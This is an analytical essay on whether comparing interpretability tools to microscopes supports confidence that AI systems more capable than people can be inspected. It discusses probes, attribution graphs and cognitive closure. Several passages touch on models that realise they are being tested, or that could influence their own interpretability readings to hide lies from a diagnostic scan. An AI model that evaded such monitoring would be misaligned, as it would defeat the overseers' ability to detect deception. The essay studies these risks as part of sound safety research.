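# Why comparing interpretability to a microscope may mislead when the mind studied is more capable than ours

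## What is claimed when interpretability is called a microscope?

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its outputs. Researchers examine and alter what happens inside the network to find out. Neural networks are the programs behind modern AI systems, including chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets a network's inner workings by adjusting them over a huge number of examples until the network performs well. The engineers who run the procedure therefore don't know in any detail how the resulting system works. Interpretability researchers often describe their tools as microscopes, telescopes or brain scanners.

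The comparison is mostly a quick way to tell outsiders what interpretability work is like. It can also be used to argue that interpretability tools can make the workings of an AI system knowable, even when that system outthinks the people studying it. The reasoning is that people cannot see microbes or infrared light, yet instruments made both knowable. Here, "more capable mind" means a system that outperforms the people studying it across the reasoning relevant to the study, whether or not it is conscious.

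### Weights, activations and features

A neural network consists of many simple computing units, called neurons, arranged in layers with connections from each layer to the next. Its weights are the fixed numbers it has learned, which set the strength of those connections. Its activations are the numbers it computes while handling a particular input, so they change from one sentence or picture to the next. Anybody with a copy of the network can print out every weight and activation, but a printout of billions of numbers doesn't explain what they do.

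Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that they take to stand for something, such as a language or a city. A feature is sometimes a single neuron but more often a combination of many. The simplest tool for finding such a combination is the linear probe, which *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains with an imaginary network of three neurons. A researcher gives the network many inputs about cats, averages each neuron's activation and gets, say, 0.8, 0 and 0.35. If each neuron is an axis, those three numbers give a direction, and later activations that point the same way suggest that cats have come up again. A reading is a tool's output about a network's internal state. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a probe's reading can show that a network holds some information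 without explaining how the network uses it.

A probe also starts from a concept the researcher already has, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its own large list of features. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from that list. People or other AI systems then look at what activates each feature and label it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the method found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He also mentions a feature, found with the same method, for "genres of music that express discontent", and thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

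### From telescope to brain scan

An early version of the comparison comes from Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) quotes an older essay in which Olah compared looking at pictures of how a network represents its data to looking through a telescope. The network is the telescope and the data are the stars, so the viewer is observing the data, not a mind. Olah allowed that one also learns something about the telescope, but mostly from its faults, as a scratch on the lens draws attention to the lens.

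In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) observed that whole sciences have begun when a new tool let people see in finer detail, as cell biology did when the microscope revealed cells. They asked whether the study of neural networks had reached a similar, if more modest, point. Their evidence came from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They gave seven arguments that certain neurons in it respond to curves at particular angles. For instance, when they rotated an image, one neuron stopped responding and another began to, and when they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, it behaved much like the original. They also found neurons they had not anticipated, which respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, a cue for the edges of objects.

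From such cases, "Zoom In" draws three claims: that networks consist of understandable features, that weights join these features into understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. It models these on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann published in 1839, and notes that Schwann's third claim, about how cells form, "turned out to be horribly wrong". It calls its own claims speculative and says that the research has only begun to explore a single vision model, InceptionV1. That model could not think better than a person, and the essay's introduction and claims contain no forecast about systems that could.

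Schwann studied cells through a microscope and was still wrong about where they come from. *Zoom In* may contain a similar mistake. Some neurons in InceptionV1 seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The essay attributed this to "superposition", in which a network spreads each feature across many neurons so that it can represent more features than it has neurons. Cammarata, the essay's second author, withdrew that explanation in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he instead blames weak tools, flaws in the network's design and a misreading of the evidence, and he now thinks most neurons are far easier to understand than he had feared. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has doubts. Nanda thinks it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture even where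 part of a neuron's role makes sense (Hindustan Times, *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, 2026). But if Cammarata is right, researchers observed these neurons for years and explained them wrongly, and better tools were only part of what they needed to correct the explanation.

Other uses of the comparison are more modest. Also in 2020, OpenAI gave the name Microscope to a website meant as a kind of shared laboratory equipment, with pictures of every significant neuron in eight or nine image models (the announcement gives both numbers). If somebody claims that a certain neuron detects cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector, other researchers can pull up the same neurons in seconds and judge for themselves.

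Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) brought the word "microscope" to language models. Researchers used the "AI microscope" it describes to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas became active on the way to the answer, Austin. When they swapped the Texas pattern for a California one, the answer changed to Sacramento. In another test, they set out to show that the model does not plan its rhymes ahead, and found that it does. The comparison is most persuasive here because the researchers found the opposite of what they expected when they used the instrument.

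Anthropic also acknowledged that even on short, simple prompts the method captures only a fraction of the computation, that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tool, and that a person needs hours to work through a prompt of a few dozen words. About future systems, the company said only that the approach would become more important as models grow more sophisticated, which leaves open whether the method will work on them.

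Amodei's essay of the same year compares interpretability to a hospital MRI scanner rather than a microscope, and the purpose becomes diagnosis. He wants a "brain scan" that has a high probability of catching tendencies to lie or seek power, among other flaws. Developers would scan a model, treat the problems and scan it again, much as doctors do with patients. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability can reliably diagnose problems in "even very advanced AI" within 5 to 10 years. Since he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, the models being scanned would presumably be at least as capable as most of the people scanning them.

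The comparison to brain imaging is partly literal. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the linear probe as essentially the same method as multi-voxel pattern analysis, which neuroscientists use to find patterns in recordings of brain activity. Brain imaging, unlike microscopy, is used to study minds, but the people scanned are on average about as capable as the people reading the scans, so it sets no precedent for studying a more capable mind.

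People still compare interpretability to a brain scan. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an October 2026 essay in the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, imagines a near-perfect scan that runs constantly on AI models in use to catch deception as it happens. The passage describes what success would bring, and its writer admits to having long doubted how far neural networks will ever be explainable.

Of these writers, only Amodei and Olah (as Hubinger reports him) make a forecast about AI at or beyond human level. Olah expected the tools to work well up to about human level and perhaps not far past it, because a network's concepts would start to become alien. Amodei is more hopeful, and he bases his view on recent results on features and circuits, and on an exercise in which several teams found a flaw that colleagues had planted in a model, rather than on the history of instruments. None of these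 writers explicitly argues that because microscopes revealed microbes, interpretability will reveal the workings of superior minds, though the comparison suggests it.

### Microscope AI

"Microscope AI", a term that Nick Cammarata coined, is instead a proposal for using advanced AI safely. As Hubinger describes it, developers would train a network to predict data without letting it act in the world. They would then look inside it to find what it had learned and decide for themselves how to use that knowledge. An ordinary user of Google Translate, for example, gets translations, whereas microscope AI would give access to all the knowledge of language implicit in the system. Here the network is the instrument for studying the world, as in Olah's telescope passage, while in Anthropic's "AI microscope" it is the object being studied.

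Success means one thing when people use a network to learn about the world and another when they inspect the network itself. A biologist who learns of a new pattern in DNA from a network can check it in the laboratory and need not care what else the network contains, but the rest matters to someone who wants to know whether the network is deceiving its users. Olah wrote that a good telescope fades from the awareness of the person looking through it, and someone examining an AI system would hardly want the system to fade in that way. So learning something about the world from a network, as Olah and colleagues did with their texture-contrast neurons, gives little evidence about whether people could inspect a more capable mind for hidden aims.

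Microscope AI does depend on interpretability, since nobody can read knowledge out of a network they cannot interpret. Any obstacle to inspecting a more capable mind is therefore also an obstacle to using one as a microscope. Olah himself thought microscope AI was unlikely to compete with agents, which are AI systems that act directly in the world, and he put most of his hope in other uses of interpretability.

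### The inference, premise by premise

The British philosopher of science Mary Hesse developed a way to judge arguments from analogy in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). One of her examples compares the molecules of a gas with billiard balls. The properties they share, such as motion and collision, make up the positive analogy. Properties that billiard balls have and molecules lack, such as colour, belong to the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of the properties that we don't yet know to be shared or not. These make the comparison useful because they give physicists something to investigate next.

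Hesse also required that the shared properties be causally relevant to the conclusion. In the familiar case, they must help cause the further property that the argument infers in the other case. Sugar and chalk are both white, but this gives no reason to expect chalk to dissolve in tea, because whiteness does not make sugar dissolve. The two things must also not be known to differ in any respect essential to the causal explanation.

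Microscopy and interpretability do have a positive analogy. In both, something goes on out of sight, a device turns it into a form that people can take in, and the users are sometimes surprised. Part of the negative analogy even favours interpretability, since researchers can read every number in a network, rerun it at will and change one piece at a time, which no early microscopist could do with a living cell. Whether people could understand a more capable mind falls in the neutral part. Hesse's causal demand then directs attention to why instruments succeeded with microbes. Size was the main obstacle, lenses removed it, and what remained was within human powers to work out, given time. Written out with everything it needs, the inference runs:

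1. People did not know about microbes or infrared light because they could not perceive them, and instruments made both knowable by turning them into something people can perceive.
2. Interpretability tools likewise turn a network's weights and activations into something people can perceive.
3. Once people can observe the workings of a more capable mind, they can come to understand them.
4. What the tools show does not depend on what that mind represents about the people using them.
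5. That mind works in parts that people can pick out and name.
6. Therefore, interpretability tools can make a more capable mind knowable.

Premise 2 assumes that the readings are accurate, a question the philosopher Ian Hacking examined for ordinary microscopes. Premises 3 to 5 are easy to overlook because nobody had reason to doubt the equivalent assumptions about microbes and light. Each of these three is open to challenge from one disanalogy, a difference between microscopy and interpretability that affects whether the conclusion carries over.

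One objection to premise 3 is that instruments extend perception but not understanding. A perceptual gap is a failure to know something because nobody can observe it, while a cognitive gap is a failure to understand something even when all of it can be observed. Microscopes and telescopes have closed perceptual gaps, so their success offers little reassurance if the gap between people and a more capable mind is cognitive. Interpretability researchers already see part of this problem in present systems. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes attention moving from what people can observe inside a model to how those observations support an explanation.

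Premise 4 fails if the mind under study can model its observers. A bacterium may react to the heat of the microscope's lamp, but it doesn't represent the biologist or what the biologist hopes to find. An AI system may represent that it is being tested, in its words or its activations. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

The objection to premise 5 is that a more capable mind may not work in parts that humans can name. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists the working assumptions that many interpretability researchers share: activations encode features, successive layers combine the features into circuits, and the circuits carry out algorithms that people can describe and understand at some level. These assumptions could fail for a more capable mind if it has no separable parts, or if its parts stand for concepts no human can learn.

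Rejecting a premise would mean that the history of instruments gives no reason to expect success. A more capable mind might still be knowable, but researchers would have to rely on direct evidence of the kind Amodei cites.

How strong the premises must be also depends on what "knowable" means. Hubinger attributes to Olah a very ambitious version, in which researchers faithfully translate a whole network into code that humans can follow, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel. Two leading teams have since moved away from such aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced that their group at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, from fully decomposing networks towards monitoring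 models for misbehaviour that they do not put into words and tracing its causes.

This narrower aim is closer to Amodei's scan. It depends less on premises 3 and 5, because an examiner might detect that a model is lying without following the rest of its reasoning or naming all of its parts. But it depends more on premise 4, because a model that can influence its own readings would have more reason to hide its lies than anything else.

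## Is better observation what the study of neural networks lacks?

Microscopes and infrared detectors let people perceive things they could not perceive before. Understanding those things took much longer and required more than the instruments.

### How seeing came before explaining

In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys distinguished three ways in which instruments extend the senses. Extrapolation extends the range of an existing sense, as an optical microscope lets people see smaller things. Conversion turns what one sense detects into a form suited to another, as a sonar screen lets a ship's crew see echoes. Augmentation lets people detect properties that no human sense registers, such as a particle's magnetic moment. In every case, the instrument gives its users something to observe, but they still have to work out what it means.

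People saw microbes about two centuries before they understood much about what microbes did. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a cloth merchant in Delft who made his own lenses, described tiny creatures in lake water in 1674. Two years later, he wrote to the Royal Society in London about some so small that historians think they were bacteria. In 1720, the English physician Benjamin Marten suggested that minute animals cause tuberculosis, but he had no way to show it.

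Louis Pasteur argued in 1857 that living microbes cause fermentation. A few years later, he boiled broth in flasks whose long, curved necks let in air but trapped dust. The broth stayed clear until he broke the neck or tipped the liquid into the bend. Robert Koch worked out the life cycle of the anthrax bacterium in 1876, and in 1882 he announced that he had found the bacterium behind tuberculosis, grown it outside the body and given animals the disease by injecting it. Microscopes had improved a great deal by then, and Koch depended on good ones. But the clouding of Pasteur's broth was visible to the naked eye, and both men also had ideas about what microbes might do and experiments that could have proved them wrong.

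In 1800, the astronomer William Herschel spread sunlight with a prism and placed thermometers in the different colours. The reading rose most just beyond the red end, where he could see no light. In Humphreys's terms, the thermometer was a converter, because it turned warmth into the visible height of a column of liquid. Herschel had found infrared radiation, but he came to believe it was different from light.

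James Clerk Maxwell supplied the explanation in 1865. He calculated how fast electromagnetic waves should travel, found a value very close to the measured speed of light, and concluded that "light itself (including radiant heat, and other radiations if any)" consists of such waves. His calculation relied on measurements of electricity and magnetism, so better observations of infrared would not have helped him.

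Both sides of the argument about interpretability can use these histories. A sceptic can point out that people observed microbes for 200 years, and infrared for 65, before anybody could explain them, and that AI developers are unlikely to wait that long. Amodei hopes for reliable brain scans of AI within 5 to 10 years. An optimist can answer that people with ordinary human minds did eventually find the explanations, so today's confusion about neural networks is weak evidence that they will stay confusing. That answer is fair but limited, since these two histories are famous partly because they ended well.

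### Complete access to the numbers

Researchers with a copy of a neural network's weights have far better access to it than Leeuwenhoek had to a bacterium. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write that these researchers can observe the network exactly, reproduce their experiments perfectly, and intervene anywhere in it as precisely as they like. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a biologist knowing every reaction in every cell of the body, but they add that understanding "remains elusive."

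Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares the same data to a perfect map of a person's brain, with a separate electrode on every neuron. Researchers can also copy some of a model's activations from one prompt into its processing of another, which has helped them find where a model stores certain facts. Yet someone with all this data still could not use it to predict how the model would answer a new prompt.

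A defender of the microscope comparison might reply that a neural network's features are still hidden, but they are hidden the way a message is hidden in a printed cipher, where the reader already has every letter and needs the key. The cipher fits better than Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own comparison of features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them.

One real gap in what researchers can observe is that they cannot try every input. They can record everything a network does on the inputs they do try, but the behaviour that matters most may appear only on one that nobody thought of. A sharper instrument would not close this gap, because each recording is already exact. Researchers would need to know which inputs to try, or understand the network well enough to predict what it does on the rest.

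### The microprocessor study

Many neuroscientists have hoped that enough data would let them explain the brain. Jonas and Kording tested that hope in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying neuroscience's standard methods to a device that engineers already understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, in the Atari games console. Another team had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon through a light microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electrical switches, connect. The microscope had captured all the detail needed to simulate the chip running real games, and the simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

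Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours" and recorded the chip as it started each one. They also disabled transistors one at a time, much as neurologists study the effects of brain injuries. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, while disabling any one of 186 others stopped only one game. The transistors perform simple operations such as addition, and none is specialised for a particular game, but a careless researcher might have concluded from these results that some were *Donkey Kong* transistors.

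They next looked for transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, because neuroscientists often study neurons this way. A few tracked it closely, but they knew from the chip's design that the five they picked as examples had no direct connection with brightness. When they averaged activity over whole regions of the chip, they saw rhythms much like brain waves, which were by-products of the computation. Pairs of transistors showed little correlation, but large groups were strongly coordinated, as neuroscientists also find in brains.

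Other methods came closer. Jonas and Kording used a statistical test called Granger causality, which checks whether one signal's past helps to predict another signal. It correctly indicated that the registers, where the chip holds numbers, affect the accumulator, where it collects results. But for *Pitfall*, it missed the influence in the other direction. An algorithm that sorted transistors by their connections found several "types", although the chip has only one physical type. Finally, the researchers reduced all the transistors' activity to six signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but the matches explained little about how the chip computes.

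An engineering student learns the chip as a hierarchy: transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and registers, and these carry out one instruction after another. None of the methods recovered that hierarchy. Jonas and Kording thought they would have done better if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running, or had used methods that look for hierarchies. They thought a theory would have helped most, because if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) draws the same lesson, that Jonas and Kording had all the data they needed but lacked a prior theory of which structures do what.

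Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study is limited evidence about neural networks, and they warn against generalising even from processors to brains. Much of what a processor does depends on the program in its memory, so three games that never get past starting up reveal few of its abilities. Interpretability researchers can choose any input and design prompts that isolate a single step of reasoning, which is close to what Jonas and Kording wished for. But the people who designed the 6502 processor could write down how it works, while researchers have no blueprint for finding a language model's equivalent of adders, because nobody designed its inner workings.

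### Why interpretability tools redescribe more than they magnify

Anthropic's attribution graphs, the method used in the Dallas and rhyming experiments, are an attempt to find such parts without a blueprint. An attribution graph is a diagram of the features active on one prompt and how they influence each other and the answer. To make one, researchers first train a second set of components, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's layers of neurons with features that are easier to label. *Circuit Tracing*, the paper that introduced the method, calls the result a "replacement model".

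The imitation is imperfect, so on each prompt the researchers add "error nodes" to make up the difference. They also copy the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, without trying to explain them. With these additions, the replacement matches the original exactly on that prompt, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes clear that it does so only because the error nodes absorb whatever the features fail to capture. The researchers then drop the weakest links and group related features by hand. Finally, they suppress or activate some of the features in the original model to check that the effects match the graph's predictions.

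Every number that goes into the graph was available beforehand. The method adds a new vocabulary for those numbers, so "redescribing" fits it better than "magnifying". Conversion is the closest of Humphreys's three categories, since the method turns a mass of numbers into a labelled diagram. But unlike Herschel's thermometer, which didn't come with a theory of heat, a list of features is already a hypothesis about what the network's parts are, and a different list might fit the same numbers.

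Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They reported that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they found this figure hard to measure precisely. The examples they published come from that quarter.

Lindsey and colleagues compare this shortfall to the limits of a microscope: "Like any microscope, our tools are limited in what they can see." The comparison is partly right, because better tools might remove blind spots such as error nodes and unexplained attention patterns. But they also found that a faithful account of the model seems to require an "overwhelmingly large causal graph", and that the raw graphs were of little use until they built an interface for exploring them. In those cases, the researchers struggled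 to make sense of what they could already see.

The figures that researchers published in 2026 mostly measure how much of the computation the features cover. The stricter measure, the replacement score, is the share of the influence running from the prompt to the answer that passes only through features and never through an error node, which nobody can interpret. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), the best of four designs scored 0.617 on average over 100 prompts, so about 38 per cent of the influence passed through at least one error node. The same design scored 0.902 for completeness, a more lenient measure that counts only the immediate inputs to each node. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports higher scores, about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness, on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, which are tiny by current standards. Even if the features scored perfectly, a person might still not understand what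 they were doing.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, came closer to measuring success. They had a language model, rather than a person, group and label the features. They gave a small model, Gemma-2-2B, 100 questions like the one about Dallas, each with a known middle step. Their system found that step in 97 of the graphs. They then tried the method on 1,000 Wikipedia snippets without knowing what they were looking for. A second language model picked out the 10 most interesting graphs, and the researchers judged two of them worth presenting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed the name of a river that the text had not yet mentioned.

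The researchers were looking for surprises and did not review the other 990 graphs, so two in a thousand is not a success rate. Still, the contrast with 97 in 100 fits Jonas and Kording's finding that it is much easier to find a part when you already know it should be there. The method is also weaker on less tidy tasks. When Patel and colleagues tried it on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture structure that other researchers had already found.

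Finding a circuit also leaves much unexplained. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, list questions that remain after researchers have found and verified one: what each part does, whether the steps amount to an algorithm a person would recognise, and whether the account holds for other prompts. They describe the usual way of answering these questions as ad hoc, with researchers looking through examples and running further experiments case by case.

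### How long would an explanation be?

Even if researchers could label every part of a network correctly, someone would still have to read the result. The largest language models have around a trillion weights or more, and a trillion weights at two bytes each fill 2 terabytes. A person who reads 250 words a minute, 8 hours a day and 250 days a year gets through 1.2 billion words in a 40-year career, which is roughly 7 gigabytes at about six bytes per word, including the space. An explanation would therefore have to be about 280 times shorter than the weights for one person to read it once.

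This calculation is crude. Because the weights contain redundancy, engineers can often store them in a quarter of the space with little loss of performance, which would lower the ratio to about 70. But ordinary software can compress English prose by a similar factor, so the two corrections roughly cancel out. Redundancy can also make a network harder to explain. Quanta Magazine describes models with many clusters of components that do the same thing, and cases where researchers switched off one part and other parts compensated. An experimenter who disables a part and sees no effect may wrongly conclude that it did nothing.

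The calculation also assumes that one person must read everything. A team of 280 could divide the weights, although no member would then know the whole model. And people rarely need a complete account. Someone checking a model for deception, for example, may not need to know how it conjugates French verbs.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott doubt that a short and faithful explanation of a huge model exists. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that researchers want an account that is highly detailed but also short enough for a person to hold in mind. They think it unlikely that anybody could fit the behaviour of a terabyte-sized model into a kilobyte, about a paragraph, because if somebody could, the model itself could probably be much smaller. They also expect a shortened account to leave out the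 rare cases that no simple rule covers, which is where the risks often lie.

According to Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah concedes much of this. The program he imagines might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and producing it might mean inspecting every neuron. The kernel was about a gigabyte of text in 2019, when Hubinger was writing. That is roughly a million times longer than a paragraph, but a person could read it in five or six years at the pace above. Olah never expected a paragraph to explain a large model, so an argument that none can does not count against him.

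Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about smaller models is harder for Olah to answer. A one-gigabyte program that did everything a two-terabyte network does would be a working replacement 2,000 times smaller. Small models often match older, larger ones on tests, but Olah's program would have to match the network's behaviour in every case, including rare ones.

It may also be unfair to hold Olah to the size of the kernel. The largest version of GPT-2, a leading language model of 2019, had 1.5 billion weights, or 3 GB at two bytes each, so a program the size of the kernel would still have been a third of that size. At the same ratio, the program for a model with a trillion weights would run to almost 670 GB and take more than ninety careers to read.

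A program that long could still be useful. Programmers don't read the whole Linux kernel before they change part of it. They look up the piece they need and trust that the rest will behave as documented. Much of a language model may also be stored facts, and a person can understand how an encyclopaedia works without reading every entry. But this reply works only if the network divides into pieces that people can consult separately. The kernel does because programmers built it that way.

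An explanation must be short in a way that people can use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, saying that people understand a set of observations when they have a shorter account from which they could reproduce the observations or predict new ones. Compression alone isn't enough, because a zip file is shorter than the document it contains but doesn't help anyone understand it.

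Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the belief that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise, meaning when they handle cases they were not trained on. They present it as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks through their internal mechanisms, is intractable without it. Hendrycks and Hiscott likewise describe as an assumption the idea that AI reasoning follows steps a person could grasp. Both pairs consider the belief unproven, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi are willing to rely on it, while Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns across many neurons at once, much as meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule.

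The evidence so far is mixed. The "overwhelmingly large" graphs that Lindsey, Olah and colleagues produced fit Olah's expectation that an explanation would be enormous, but the error nodes mean that researchers have not yet achieved the faithfulness he also expected. More encouragingly, they also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku handles some concepts with the same features whatever the language, and does so more than a smaller, less capable model does. One general mechanism takes less explaining than a separate one for each language, so a more capable model need not require a proportionally longer explanation. But this comparison covers only two models, and a more capable mind would presumably also do many more things that need explaining.

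## Can a tool make up for a difference in intelligence?

If an explanation is hard only because it is long, many readers can divide it among themselves or work through it over many years. But there might be some explanations that people couldn't understand even after reading every word. The microscope comparison is useful for these only if some tool can improve a person's understanding as a lens improves eyesight.

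### What a monkey would see of an electron

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), called this second kind of limit cognitive closure. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. Closure depends on the mind, so something closed to a rat may be open to a monkey, and something closed to a monkey may be open to a person. A property is no less real because a mind is closed to it.

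McGinn separates this from perceptual closure. No species can perceive everything without instruments, and the invisible parts of the electromagnetic spectrum are as real as the visible ones. Instruments can overcome perceptual closure, as Herschel's thermometers did with infrared. McGinn's example of cognitive closure is a monkey, which can't grasp the concept of an electron. He doesn't discuss giving the monkey equipment, but a cloud chamber, a device in which charged particles leave visible trails of droplets, probably wouldn't help. The monkey would see the same trails as a physicist and still have no idea that electrons exist.

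McGinn also describes an imaginary mind that can conceive only of what it can perceive. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that every idea is a copy of an earlier impression, such as a sight or a feeling, and McGinn calls a mind that really worked this way a Humean mind. It could not form the idea of an atom, because it has never perceived one, so it could not explain anything that depends on atoms. It might still notice that there was something to explain, but it would never be able to explain it.

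A stronger microscope would be the right way for a Humean mind to understand more, since new sights would supply new ideas. But McGinn thinks Hume was wrong about human minds. People can understand things they cannot perceive. Chemists reasoned about atoms long before anybody had an image of one, and Maxwell explained infrared from measurements of electricity and magnetism. Researchers can also observe all of a network's weights and still lack the concepts to understand them.

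McGinn argued that some natural property of the brain produces consciousness, and that people cannot grasp this property because neither introspection nor the study of the brain gives them the concept. Little of that argument applies here. Interpretability researchers want to know how a network computes its answers, whether or not it feels anything, and they don't rely on introspection to find out. But they can still apply McGinn's general point that every mind forms its concepts in some particular way, and that nobody should assume the human way reaches every true explanation. He also observes that people may recognise a problem without being able to solve it. He calls long failure suggestive but not conclusive, and interpretability researchers have been trying for far less time than philosophers of mind.

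### A rule with a million cases

Someone trying to understand a more capable mind might fall short in three ways, and tools affect each differently. They might lack capacity, meaning the memory and speed to hold an explanation and work through it. They might lack a concept that the explanation uses. Or they might have the capacity and the concepts but never think of the explanation.

Suppose a machine checks 20 conditions, each either true or false, and answers yes or no. The conditions can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or 1,048,576, so a complete table of the machine's behaviour has that many rows and fills about 21,000 pages at 50 rows a page. Hardly anybody could memorise the table, but storing it on paper or a computer makes up for our limited memory. A computer needs only about 131 kilobytes for the answers, less than a typical photograph takes up.

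Suppose the answer in the table is yes exactly when an odd number of the conditions are true. Anyone who knows this rule no longer needs the table. The printed table doesn't include the rule, and a sharper printout wouldn't either, because the rule depends on the concept of an odd number. Someone who had never learned to count could still acquire that concept, for instance by crossing off true conditions in pairs and checking whether one is left over.

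Even a person who has the concept may miss the rule. Someone who studies one condition at a time will find no pattern, because the answer is yes in exactly half the cases whether that condition is true or false. The same holds for any group of up to 19 conditions. The pattern appears only when someone thinks to change one condition, leaves the other 19 alone, and sees the answer flip every time. A researcher who correctly suspected that the machine checks whether an odd number of conditions in some subset are true could identify the subset in 21 trials, one with every condition false and 20 with a single different condition true.

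Most rules have no such one-line description, because there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 ways to fill in the answers and far fewer short descriptions. Whatever coding system people choose, fewer than one rule in 500 can be described in a way that is at least 10 bits shorter than the full list of answers. Even a far more intelligent being would need the same table to describe a completely arbitrary rule. Trained networks are not arbitrary, since they could not handle new cases well without picking up regularities. But parts of what they learn may be little more than tables, and failing to summarise those parts would not mean that people lack a concept.

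The example also bears on a dispute about McGinn's monkey. Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, defends the comparison with animals against the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel. They object that people, unlike animals, can understand the questions, and that anyone who understands a question can understand its possible answers. Dennett adds that if people can understand every short English sentence, they should be able to understand the book of such sentences, under 500 pages long, that best solves a problem. Demircioglu replies that some limits on animal minds have nothing to do with whether animals understand questions. He claims only that the comparison makes it a serious possibility that some problems are beyond human understanding.

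The million-row table is also a problem for Dennett. Each row is a sentence a child could understand, but someone who read every row might still not know what the machine was doing. Dennett could fairly reply that his book would contain the best statement of the rule, "an odd number are true", instead of the table. But he would then be assuming that the best statement is short, which is the point in dispute when the mind is more capable than ours.

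Real cases are harder to sort into these shortfalls. In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2022) describes neural networks that learn from simulated data to identify top quarks, which are unstable particles, from what they decay into. The networks do significantly better than methods built on physicists' knowledge of what to look for. Researchers can extract a few familiar measurements from such a network, such as evidence of a particle called the W boson, but Schwartz says the network always does better than those measurements alone.

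Schwartz concludes that the machine has a "qualitatively different way of understanding data", and he expects the unexplained part to grow. But that part might consist of many small, ordinary corrections. Physicists would then have the concepts they need but not the capacity to keep track of every correction. Schwartz's two-page comment doesn't establish whether physicists lack concepts or capacity. The difference matters because a computer can store and apply any number of small corrections, but that wouldn't give a physicist a missing concept.

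### How far can people extend their minds?

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confuses two kinds of failure. In representational closure, people cannot produce a true theory of something. In psychological closure, they may have the true theory but can never grasp it intuitively. Quantum mechanics may be an example of psychological closure. It allows a particle to be in two places at once, which is extremely hard to make sense of, but physicists can still use Schrödinger's equation to describe accurately how particles behave. McGinn's evidence, on their reading, is mostly his own bewilderment, which shows at most that people lack an intuitive grasp. Vlerick and Boudry concede in a footnote that they have refuted only his argument, and that human minds may still be closed to some things.

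Vlerick and Boudry's distinction would make interpretability less demanding, because engineers would not need an intuitive feel for a network if they had a theory that let them calculate what it would do. But a copy of the network already predicts its behavior perfectly, and nobody counts running the copy as understanding. Besides correct outputs, Vlerick and Boudry also require a coherent web of accurate representations that bear on the relevant facts. Quantum mechanics is useful because physicists can apply a few equations to cases that nobody has tried. Even with a comparable theory of a more capable mind, engineers would still need to know which calculation would show, for example, whether the model is lying.

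Boudry and Vlerick, writing with the physicist Taner Edis, extended their reply from theories to tools in *The end of science?* (2020). They complain that pessimists judge the human mind by what the brain can do on its own. Writing, mathematics, computers and other people extend thought, just as Geiger counters and X-ray film extend the senses. No scientist could model the climate unaided. Probably no single scientist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does.

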